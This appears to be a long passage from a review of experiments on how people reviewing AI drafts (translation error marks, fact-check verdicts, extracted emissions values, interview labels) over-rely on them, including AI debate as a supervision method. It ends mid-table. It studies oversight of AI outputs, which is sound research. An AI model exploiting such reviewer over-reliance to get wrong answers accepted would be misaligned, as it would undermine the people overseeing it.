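The last row has two figures per language because two raters for each document edited a machine's marks. Roles were assigned at random, so the two figures should differ only by chance, yet they differ by 0.022 in one language and 0.028 in the other, which is as large as most of the effects in the table. The German results somewhat favour the machine drafts, but much of the benefit, and possibly all of it, may come from looking again. There is no sign that editing a machine's marks improved verdicts on pairs of translations more than editing one's own. Measured against $h_j \mid h_k$, raters who had edited a machine's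 marks scored 0.552 for Chinese and 0.630 for German, compared with 0.553 and 0.641 for raters who had edited their own.

A team that wants to save money will show its raters the machine's marks the first time they see a translation, but no rater in this experiment saw the marks that early.

The data offer some reassurance that editing machine marks does not pull annotators towards a common machine standard. If it did, two people who had each edited a machine's marks should agree especially well. Their F1 was 0.380 for Chinese and 0.422 for German, almost the same as the F1 between one such person and someone who had edited a colleague's marks (0.375 and 0.428). But the two had always edited marks from different machines. The pull could be much stronger when a whole team starts from one model's marks, as the translators given GPT-4's marks did.

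### A blind comparison with an independent judge

An older study, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), had a better test of quality. It studied parsers, programs that label the grammar of a sentence. Five trained students at MIT worked on 360 sentences from English learners' essays. For each sentence, one student labelled every word from scratch and another corrected those labels. Two more each corrected the output of a different parser. Reviewers didn't know whether a draft came from a person or a program. The fifth student then compared the three corrected versions wherever they differed, also without knowing where each came from.

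One parser, Turbo, matched the human-based version on 82% of words. It matched the corrected version of its own output on 89%, and the corrected version of the other parser's output on 84%. So reviewers had left in many choices that were not in the human-based version, especially those specific to the parser whose draft they were correcting.

The fifth student preferred the human-based labels in 57–64% of the disagreements. This rose to 74–85% when the reviewer had approved a label that only one of the parsers had proposed, but the preference nearly disappeared (52–58%) when both had proposed it. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review only the labels on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch.

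Two people had worked on each human-based version and only one on each parser-based version, which gave the human-based versions an advantage unrelated to machines. A colleague's edited marks have the same advantage in the MQM study. But the second person's work doesn't easily explain why reviewers left the parser's own quirks in place. These reviewers deferred to a machine without knowing that it was one, even though the format was designed to stop them from approving labels passively. If a new expert had ranked the edited MQM marks in the same way, the Google researchers would not have had to infer quality from agreement.

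### What a hidden origin leaves untested

Hiding who made the error marks removes any effect of reviewers' opinions of AI, but most reviewers outside an experiment know that a model made the marks. The MQM figures can't measure how much that knowledge matters.

It is also unclear whether disclosing the source would lead annotators to change more marks or fewer. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 297 people with a background in computer science edit abstracts of research papers, some written by the papers' authors and some by GPT-4o. Those who didn't know the source changed an average of 310 characters in the human abstracts and 245 in the machine's, while those who did know changed 248 and 211. Only the drop for human abstracts was statistically significant, and the researchers suspect that people were reluctant to rewrite another person's writing. If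 raters feel the same about error marks, telling them the source could reduce edits to a colleague's marks more than it increases edits to a machine's. However, editing prose differs from judging errors, and in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* annotators found a model's suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew that an AI had made them.

Raters may also have guessed who made the marks. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some participants suspected that comments labelled as human were written by AI because they seemed too polished, and others thought typos in comments labelled as AI were signs of a person. An MQM rater might recognise her own marks, or notice that some drafts had barely a third as many marks as a colleague would make. Newer models' marks could be harder to tell from a person's. In Perrella and colleagues' comparison on Chinese to English, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and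 Qwen3 matched independent human marks about as well as another person did.

To measure trust in a known AI, researchers would need to show two groups of raters the same machine marks and tell only one group which model made them.

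## Fact-checking with a model's verdict, evidence, reasoning or confidence

The translators who edited error marks saw where a model had found fault, but no argument for each mark. Other drafts contain a verdict, the reasoning behind it, quotations from sources, or a number for how sure the model is. Li and colleagues concluded from the CoEval study that reviewers accept a draft when it is justified. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the effect of justification more directly by showing raters different parts of a model's fact-checks. Raters followed wrong verdicts most when they also saw the model's reasoning. Quotations without a verdict helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

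### Sentences the model was unsure about

The material was 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about green lakes, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae". Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers took the majority label as the truth. For the experiments, the researchers recruited raters through the recruitment site Prolific, selected them for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking, and let them search the web.

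The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence is the share of the remaining outputs that gave this verdict:

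$$c = \frac{\max(n_{\text{accurate}},\ n_{\text{inaccurate}})}{n_{\text{accurate}} + n_{\text{inaccurate}}}$$

On average 33 outputs remained. If 20 of 33 call a sentence accurate, the verdict is "accurate" and the confidence is 0.61.

Over the whole set the assistant was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority vote of unassisted raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or below, the assistant managed only 60.5% and the raters 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore let the assistant decide the other sentences and gave these 280 to people, which raised the overall accuracy to 89.3%. (They chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.)

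The 280 sentences are a hard test of reviewing because two in five of the assistant's verdicts on them are wrong. On the sentences left to the assistant alone, about 92% of its verdicts were correct.

### What the raters saw

In the main experiment, ten separate groups rated sentences. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw two opposing outputs.

In a sample output about strawberries and vitamin C, the evidence consists of quotations with links, stating that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day, that raw strawberries contain 58.8 mg per 100 g, and that the content of fresh strawberries generally ranges from 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. In its reasoning, the model compares 58.8 with 40 and concludes that strawberries are a good source. The verdict is "accurate" and the confidence is "high (95%)".

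A rater who sees only the quotations has to make the comparison herself, and may notice that 5 mg would be just an eighth of the daily need. The verdict is probably still right, but the reasoning leaves that range out, so someone who reads it first sees a calculation without the figure that complicates it.

All the groups with help also saw warnings that the output could be misleading, so any over-reliance the experiment found occurred despite those warnings.

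### When the assistant was right and when it was wrong

Jain and colleagues define under-reliance as how often a rater still gets a sentence wrong when the assistant's verdict is right. Over-reliance occurs if raters with help do worse than raters without it on sentences where the verdict is wrong. The comparison matters because these sentences were harder for everyone, so raters could get them wrong without being misled. However, it captures only the net effect on a group. If the help misleads ten people and leads eight others to the right answer, the measure shows a loss of only two.

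| Accuracy of individual raters | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | about 85% | about 45% |

(The 45% is an estimate, based on the other figures in the row and on the regression below.)

Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict to the evidence made people more accurate on sentences the assistant had got right and much less accurate on those it had got wrong. These effects mostly cancel out in overall accuracy.

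Evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the help had no effect, was 0.023. This result isn't very strong because the study compared nine forms of help with one baseline, and the common Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons requires a p-value below 0.0056. Search results without the selected quotations hardly helped (68.7%), although raters spent the most time on them.

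If raters judged independently and each had the accuracy in the table on every sentence of a given kind, two raters would give the same rating on about 57% of sentences without help, 62% with evidence, and 65% with the reasoning and verdict added. Adding the reasoning and verdict produces the most agreement but not the most correct ratings. Real agreement would be higher in all three groups because some sentences are easier than others, but the order would probably stay the same.

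Whether a verdict is worth showing depends on how often it's right. If the assistant is right on a share $q$ of the sentences, the full output and the evidence alone lead to equal accuracy when

$$85q + 45(1-q) = 79.3q + 64(1-q)$$

which gives a $q$ of about 0.77. Below that, evidence alone is better. Above it, the verdict wins, which fits Jain and colleagues' finding that some other kinds of help overtake evidence where the assistant is more confident. But even with help, raters who judged the whole set did not beat the assistant, so on the confident sentences a verdict mostly improves people's accuracy by getting them to agree with a model that does better without them.

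### Which combinations misled people

To test for over-reliance, Jain and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of a correct rating. For the sentences that the assistant got wrong, it amounts to

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + \beta_{\text{help}} + u_{\text{rater}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct rating, $a$ is the level without help, $u$ allows for better and worse raters, and $\beta$ is the effect of the help. A negative $\beta$ means over-reliance. Unassisted raters were right on 61.5% of these sentences, which is odds of 1.6 to 1. A $\beta$ of −0.768 multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.768} \approx 0.46$. That leaves 0.74 to 1, or an accuracy of about 43%.

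| Shown with the verdict | $\beta$ when the assistant was wrong | p-value | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and reasoning | −0.768 | below 0.001 | 43% |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | −0.636 | below 0.001 | 46% |
| Confidence only | −0.356 | 0.042 | 53% |

Showing a verdict on its own, or reasoning without a verdict, also had negative effects, but they were not significant. Jain and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on a verdict when it comes with any further information, whether reasoning or a confidence score.

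The rule is less sharp than it sounds, because the largest effect that missed significance, −0.343, is almost the same as the −0.356 for a verdict with a confidence score. The effect of a verdict with both evidence and reasoning clearly stands out, at about twice that size. Perhaps raters who doubt a bare verdict look things up, whereas the reasoning resolves their doubts before they start searching.

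Showing raters the confidence score did little to warn them. The score was never above 62% on these 280 sentences, and the researchers had told raters that they could read it as the chance that the assistant was right. Yet adding it to the full output moved the estimate only from 43% to 46%.

### An earlier result with GPT-3.5

Si, Goyal and colleagues found much the same pattern two years earlier in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether claims were true. People had deliberately written the claims to be hard to check. GPT-3.5's explanations, which included a verdict, were right for 78% of the claims.

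| Accuracy of crowdworkers | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, passages and explanations worked about equally well (73% and 74%), but people took one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with passages. Explanations did harm only in the cases in the right-hand column, where people given a wrong explanation did worse than people given nothing.

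Those who had both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages. Yet when the explanation was wrong, they got 43% of claims right, against 54% for those with passages alone. The groups are small and that gap could be chance, but accuracy fell similarly among Jain and colleagues' raters, from 64% with evidence to about 45% when the reasoning and verdict were added. Evidence seems to protect people from errors less well when they can also see the model's conclusion.

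When people caught a wrong explanation without passages, the most common reason (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 said it was false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. A reader can spot that contradiction without outside knowledge, but nothing in the text showed the error when GPT-3.5 wrote that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins (he ranked fifth). As models improve, they will probably contradict themselves less, and reviewers who rely on contradictions will catch fewer errors.

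### Reasons that people can check

A model's reason for its verdict can change a reviewer's mind by giving her something to verify, such as a quotation or a step in an argument, or just by making the verdict sound right. Reasons she can verify should lead her to accept more correct verdicts and fewer wrong ones. If she accepts more of both, the reason has persuaded her without helping her tell them apart.

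*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* directly compares explanations with sources in a 2025 experiment. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Explanations with visible inconsistencies also reduced over-reliance, as the Hughes example would suggest.

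Whether a text can be checked depends on the reader as well as the text. In Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, university students answered ten logic questions from the US law school admission test. All saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. Some also saw its explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the probability the model gave each option.

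| Shown with the model's answer | Chose the model's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

This is the best result for machine reasoning in any of these experiments. The model's explanations helped students both accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones, and the students who saw them got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 60% for the model alone. This fits the idea that reasons help when people can check them, because the question contains everything needed to judge the argument and a student can test each step against it. But each group had only 20 students, there were only ten questions, and even the best group missed more than half of the model's errors.

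On visual puzzles, where students infer a missing picture from a pattern, the same researchers found no such benefit. In one experiment, 27 students chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the picture. They could revise their answer after each step, which let the experiment separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was about the same after the explanation (48.8%). Confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation.

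In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. They chose people who could follow the subject but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
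|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' table, people who saw the model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with arguments for both sides. This doesn't really support the paper's claim that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments were "persuasive but not informative". That description fits the one-sided arguments somewhat better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose too, though by less than four points. With 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, a difference of seven points between two groups could easily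 be chance.

Showing a model's reasoning can also lead reviewers to use less of their own knowledge, an effect that accuracy on the model's answers doesn't capture. Much of the reason for having a reviewer in an evaluation workflow is that they sometimes know something the model doesn't, for example that the shop's refund policy changed last week. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) compared showing people no reasoning, brief reasoning and extensive reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The group shown no reasoning saw a message that the AI was thinking, so every group knew that it reasoned and only the display differed. Seeing the reasoning increased people's trust and made them rely less on what they knew themselves.

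### Arguments on both sides

If one-sided reasoning draws people towards a wrong verdict, showing them the other side as well might help. Jain and colleagues' tenth group saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This is a minimal form of debate, an approach to supervising AI in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person or another model judges.

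On sentences that the assistant normally got wrong, raters who saw both of its outputs did about as well as unassisted raters, so there was no sign of over-reliance. This is partly because the design kept raters from knowing which of the two verdicts was the assistant's usual one, so they had no single verdict to defer to. Seeing the same system generate arguments for both verdicts may also have shown them that a fluent argument is weak evidence.

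But the debate group had the lowest overall accuracy of the ten groups, at 64.9%. That was significantly below the group with evidence, but not the group without help. Jain and colleagues say that debate increased under-reliance. They point out that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and that raters had twice as much text to read as with the next longest kind of help and may have stopped reading. If raters did ignore the assistant, that would also have reduced over-reliance.

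The 2023 experiment with crowdworkers found a similar trade-off. Showing them explanations for both sides instead of one raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the rest. They mostly chose the side that sounded more convincing.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, show why presenting arguments on both sides can hurt. They asked people to rate how plausible an answer to an everyday question was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and added arguments by GPT-4o for the answer, against it, or both. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The accepted answer was the bedroom, and the argument against it was that many people share a bedroom, so it may not be private.

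| Change in average rating, on two sets of questions | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
| Argument against it | −1.39 and −1.08 | −0.49 and −0.45 |
| Both arguments | −0.75 and −0.65 | +0.05 and −0.17 |

(The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with other annotators.)

People know what a bedroom is for without GPT-4o's help, but an argument against a correct answer still lowered their rating of it by more than a full point. Evidently, people can be swayed by a reason even when they are able to check it. An argument *for* a correct answer also lowered its rating slightly. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending an obvious answer made people suspect it wasn't so obvious.

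The effects of the two arguments did not cancel out when people saw both. The gap between the scores of correct and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 points with no arguments to 0.97 with both on one set of questions, and from 1.94 to 1.46 on the other. When people already have a good idea of the answer, showing them arguments for both sides makes the weaker side seem stronger than it is.

Debate might help people more when they start out ignorant or mistaken. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested it on scientific and technological developments that few people know about. They designed the study so that about half the participants would start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read a three-round debate between two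 copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters could respond to each other's earlier arguments and had to keep each turn under 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

Average accuracy barely changed with a single adviser, from 51.3% before to 48.8% after. The researchers had the adviser argue for the true statement in some sessions and for the false one in others. If it argued for each equally often and everybody believed it, accuracy would be 50%. The average is therefore consistent with people either following the adviser completely or ignoring it. The two groups also started from different levels, and their final accuracies are only nine points apart, a gap that chance could explain if each group had about a hundred people.

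*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also favours debate over a single adviser. The experiment used GPT-4o and recorded people's judgements before and after the debate or advice. Unlike the Google DeepMind raters, participants could also ask the debaters questions.

In the earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues reviewed, debate tended to help when the debaters had seen a text that was hidden from the judge, but it did not reliably help when everyone had the same information. This may also help explain the mixed results, because the Google DeepMind raters could search the web themselves and so had less to learn from an argument than someone who depends on the debaters for every fact.

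### Pay and practice

Jain and colleagues tested whether over-reliance comes from a lack of effort by offering some new groups a bonus equal to an hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Among unassisted raters, the bonus seems to have raised accuracy on the hardest sentences, those the assistant got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw the verdict with evidence and reasoning were still far less accurate on these sentences. Their regression coefficient was −1.108 compared with the unassisted bonus group, which implies an accuracy of roughly 40%.

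So the bonus made people better at judging alone but no better at resisting a wrong verdict, which suggests that laziness isn't the whole explanation. People who wanted the bonus could even have had good reason to follow the assistant, if they assumed it was usually right and didn't know that the researchers had chosen sentences on which it was often wrong.

Practice changed the results more than money did. In a later round, where many raters had already done similar work, unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score now lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

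This also weakens the study's most quoted result. Accuracy on the whole set was 91.3% when people with evidence rated the 280 sentences, compared with 89.3% when people without help did. The raters with evidence came from a pool open to everyone who had taken part before, while those without help were new to the task. When experienced raters did the work in the later round, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. At least half of the two-point gain may therefore have come from practice, a possibility Jain and colleagues also raise.

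They say the right form of help keeps changing. Anyone who runs a review workflow may therefore choose a display that works well in tests with newly hired reviewers but holds the same people back a few months later. Some of the team have since left Google DeepMind to continue the work at Sampura Research, a nonprofit.

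## Checking image labels: the effort of correcting and the reviewer's attitude to AI

The raters in the Google DeepMind experiment chose "accurate" or "inaccurate" whatever the assistant had concluded, so disagreeing took no more clicks than agreeing. In many review tools, disagreeing takes more work. The reviewer at the shop can approve a draft score of 4 with one click, but to change it she may have to pick a new score and write a new reason. If she rarely changes a score, it may be because she trusts the model or because she is avoiding the extra work.

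Jacob Beck, a statistician at LMU Munich, studied both machine labelling and human review for his doctorate. *Toward Integrating ChatGPT Into Satellite Image Annotation Workflows* (Beck, Kemeter and colleagues, 2025) compared a domain expert with 15 other annotators, some human and some automated. The task was to sort satellite images of industrial land into three classes (LMU Munich, *Image Annotation Using GPT*). In a simulation, sending only the images with low certainty scores to people cut costs by more than half with little loss of quality. This result helps a team decide who should label which image, but it doesn't show what people will do with a suggestion they have to check. Beck tested that in a separate experiment with tables from company reports rather than images.

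### A box to tick or a value to find

The tables came from a real review project. Beck, Steinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*, had GPT-4 extract greenhouse gas emissions from 139 company reports, and two non-experts checked each report. They ticked a box if a value was right, but if it was wrong they had to choose one of seven reasons and enter the correct value or unit. For 83 of the reports, the two agreed on everything and neither asked for an expert, so their version went straight into the final dataset. Any GPT-4 error that both people let through in those reports now counts as a correct answer, and both had an incentive to let errors through because accepting a value took less effort than correcting it.

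Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific for *Bias in the Loop* and paid them £1.95 each to check ten tables. On one screen, the suggestion was that a company's Scope 3 emissions for 2020 were 533, "according to the AI". (Scope 3 covers emissions along a company's value chain, other than its direct emissions and those from the electricity it buys.) The table gave 533 for 2020 and 869 for 2019, so the suggestion was right.

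The researchers wrote these suggestions by hand, not with AI, which let them decide exactly which were wrong. They modelled the errors on ones GPT-4 had made in the earlier project. A suggestion could have the wrong year, the wrong scope, a garbled number, or a value that broke the rules for what counts, for example because it didn't cover the whole company.

The researchers randomly varied three things:

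- Half the participants only had to flag a wrong suggestion, while the other half also had to enter the correct value.
- The suggestions for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Results come from the other seven tables, where everyone saw four wrong suggestions and three right ones.

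### When objecting takes more work

Suppose a reviewer thinks a suggestion is wrong with probability $p$. Getting the decision right is worth $b$ to her, whether in money or satisfaction, and entering a correction costs her $k$ in effort. Objecting is worthwhile if

$$p\,b - k > (1-p)\,b, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2b}$$

In a tool where flagging takes no effort, a reviewer objects to any suggestion she thinks is more likely wrong than right. In a tool where the effort of a correction offsets a fifth of the benefit of a right decision, she objects only when she is more than 60% sure the suggestion is wrong. A reviewer who is 55% sure will therefore flag the suggestion in the first tool and approve it in the second. Some of the doubtful suggestions she approves in the second tool will be wrong and others right, so she should miss more errors but also make fewer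 needless corrections.

Both happened. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, his dissertation, gives regression coefficients for an earlier analysis of the same experiment, from which one can estimate the rates. These are for the regression's reference group (young Asian American women who worked fast and were relatively sceptical of AI), averaged over the other conditions:

| Estimated share | Flag only | Correct value required |
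|---|---|---|
| All suggestions rejected | 55.6% | 49.8% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 30.5% | 35.2% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 38.6% | 31.2% |
| Decisions that were right | 65.4% | 66.1% |

Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so a perfect reviewer would reject 57% of them. People who only had to flag errors rejected very close to that share, but they accepted about three in ten of the wrong suggestions and rejected more than a third of the right ones. These mistakes nearly cancelled out, which makes the edit rate a very misleading measure of how well they reviewed.

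Accuracy across all participants was slightly higher when a correction was required (68%) than when it wasn't (66%), but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics. By the estimates in the table, the requirement would lower accuracy only with a very poor model, one that got more than about 60% of its suggestions wrong. In their abstract, Beck and colleagues emphasise the harm, writing that the requirement "reduced human engagement" and led people to accept more errors. A team that cares mostly about missed errors may still want to avoid the requirement.

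Effort may not be the only reason for the change. Participants who have to enter the correct value must look for it, and may find that the suggestion was right. That would reduce needless corrections, but it wouldn't explain why people also missed more errors, so at least part of the effect probably comes from the added difficulty of objecting. Participants who don't object aren't necessarily lazy, since they may be fairly sure that a value is wrong but unable to find the right one.

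One confusing table also accounts for much of the result. A company can base its reported Scope 2 emissions on either its own electricity contracts or the average emissions of the local grid. The suggestion for BlackBerry's table was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it, because they had to know the difference between these methods to see that it was right. If this table was among the three with right suggestions in the final seven, as the overall rates suggest, it produced roughly three quarters of all the needless corrections. With clearer tables, people would make fewer needless corrections, leaving fewer for the requirement to prevent.

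Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them. This removes the extra effort of objecting. It also makes a false alarm less harmful, because the second group can notice that the flagged value was right.

### Pay and first impressions

Paying people a bonus for accuracy had no meaningful effect on any of the measures. If effort keeps people from objecting, the bonus should have helped, because a larger $b$ brings the threshold back towards one half. Contrary to this prediction, the dissertation's regression estimated that, among people who had first seen three right suggestions, requiring a correction lowered the rejection rate by 9 points with the bonus and 4 points without it. Among those who had first seen three wrong ones, the drop was about 5 points either way, so the difference in the first group may well be chance.

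The incentive was also weak, since a participant with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, or about 4% of the fee. Jain and colleagues offered their fact-checking raters a full hour's pay, but those raters also followed wrong verdicts. In his dissertation, Beck reviews earlier research and finds that higher wages attract more annotators but don't reliably make them more accurate, and that results on bonuses for accuracy are mixed.

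A bonus for accuracy is also hard to apply in practice, because a team that already knew the right answers wouldn't need annotators. Beck mentions agreement with the majority as one imperfect substitute. This would be a bad choice in a review workflow, because if most reviewers leave a wrong draft unchanged, the person who corrects it loses the bonus.

Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong made no difference to how people treated the other seven. This seems to conflict with the finding that translators accepted fewer of GPT-4's marks just after a planted error, but the translators' distrust faded within a few documents. Beck and colleagues averaged over all seven later tables, which could easily hide a brief drop in trust on the fourth. Nobody can check this because the software did not record the order of the tables. Participants also got no feedback, so those who missed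 the early errors had no reason to become suspicious.

### Sceptics and enthusiasts

A week before the task, Beck and colleagues invited people to a seemingly unrelated survey with six questions about AI and automation. Of the 3,187 who completed it, 1,230 went on to check the tables. The task's other participants had not taken the survey.

People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors. In the dissertation's regression, those above the median in favourability accepted an estimated 38.9% of wrong suggestions, compared with 31.5% for those below it (in the reference group, with no bonus and no correction required). The favourable group also made slightly fewer needless corrections, at 34.7% compared with 37.4%. The sceptics caught about seven more errors per hundred wrong suggestions but made only about three more needless corrections per hundred right ones, so they were not simply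 readier to object.

Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The dissertation's figures don't support this. The coefficient of attitude on missed errors is 0.323, while the largest one for an ethnic group is 0.743. Time spent also mattered more. The fastest quarter of participants missed an estimated 31.5% of errors and the third quarter only 19.3%. Beyond the fastest quarter, extra time made little further difference, which may be why the simple correlation between time and accuracy is close to zero. (The later analysis divides attitudes into four groups instead of two, so the gap between its extremes may be larger.)

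The cause is also uncertain, because attitudes can't be randomly assigned. Sceptics may be better at resisting a machine's suggestions, or they may be better at reading tables. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had no group that extracted the values without suggestions, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart. Without that group, the results also can't show how many of the accepted errors were due to over-reliance.

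Attitude could affect accuracy through effort, because someone who expects few errors has less reason to look for them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was told how often AI-written drafts contained an error and could look up each line of a draft. It looked up either nothing or everything in 96% of reviews, and switched to full checking at a stated error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. People may change their behaviour less abruptly. In Beck and colleagues' data, the gap between sceptics and enthusiasts remained after controlling for time spent, so the sceptics weren't just slower.

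Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the enthusiasts. These participants are the kind of annotators a project would normally get if it hired without asking about people's views. Beck and colleagues add that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most, may overlook errors when they evaluate systems themselves. The same could apply to a team that builds an LLM evaluator and then reviews its scores.

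### From emissions tables to quality scores

Participants caught 82% of the garbled numbers and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules. A wrong quality score is closer to this last kind of error, because reviewers can't detect it by checking a table, and often no rule determines what the score should be. High detection rates for copying errors are therefore weak evidence of how many poor scores reviewers would catch.

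*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study of video advertisements, comes closer to evaluating quality. Five people reviewed 120 AI-generated ads with the findings of AI judges on the screen, and accepted 75% of the findings about the product. Only 46% were right when measured against labels from people who could not see the findings. Some of the difference may be real faults that people overlooked when they worked alone. But one reviewer, who marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when the findings were hidden, marked 59% of scenes when they were visible, close to the other reviewers' 64%. Showing the findings brought people with different standards closer together, even on the concrete question of whether a product looks right.

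The effect of effort should carry over more easily, but its size depends on the tool. Changing a 4 to a 3 takes a click, whereas rewriting the model's reason takes thought and typing, and a translator has to mark each error the model missed by hand. For ELI5 answers, Li and colleagues' reviewers changed scores about twice as often as evidence, perhaps partly because evidence takes more work to replace. For the stories, they changed both about equally often, so effort can't be the whole explanation. A team could test the effect of effort by letting a random half of its reviewers reject a draft without replacing it. If they object more often than the others, some approvals in the usual workflow came from the effort of correcting rather than agreement with the model.

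## Labelling interview quotations where several answers are reasonable

A remark about why somebody got vaccinated may fit several labels or none, whereas a company's emissions table has a correct value for Scope 3, even if reviewers sometimes fail to find it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment published in July 2025 by Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of MIT, tested how crowdworkers use a model's suggested labels for such remarks. The crowdworkers adopted most of the suggestions, and the model looked far more accurate when scored against their labels than against labels made without its help.

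### Twenty labels and five annotators

The quotations came from recorded community conversations. In 2022, the New York City health department and its partners held 28 small-group dialogues about vaccination and about the help people had found during the pandemic. A 2021 series in Boston, held before the mayoral election, dealt with problems in marginalised communities. For each collection, community partners wrote a codebook, a list of labels with definitions. The New York codebook has 20 labels and the Boston one has 41. Schroeder and colleagues took 200 quotations from each collection, averaging about 600 characters.

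In one quotation, the speaker praises a place called Phipps for its children's activities and says that people get jobs there. The model suggested the label "employers". The codebook defines this label as a workplace that played a part in someone's health decisions, but the speaker mentions no health decision. An annotator could instead choose the label for resources that helped, whose definition includes employment, or decide that no label fits.

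Some disagreement about such quotations can come from flawed instructions rather than different values or readings. In the published codebook, the example for wanting to avoid the virus is a remark about a church that helped with childcare, evidently copied from another label. The codebook also defines "reducing barriers" as any mention of a barrier, but the annotation screen lists that label under the positive roles of community organisations, so two careful people could easily apply it in opposite ways.

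The experiment involved 410 crowdworkers from Prolific (350 according to the abstract of the conference version). Most saw about 20 quotations, and five people labelled each quotation. The final set of labels consisted of those that at least three of the five had chosen. For New York, the researchers compared four conditions:

- no suggestions,
- a list below the quotation, headed "Suggested tags:",
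- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI:",
- suggested labels highlighted in colour among the checkboxes.

A November 2023 version of GPT-4 supplied the suggestions. The researchers repeated the plain list with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B and ran a smaller comparison on the Boston quotations.

### What people did with the suggestions

To measure influence, Schroeder and colleagues calculated what share of the model's labels the annotators also gave:

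| Annotators who gave the suggested label | No suggestions (compared with GPT-4's labels) | GPT-4's suggestions | Llama's suggestions |
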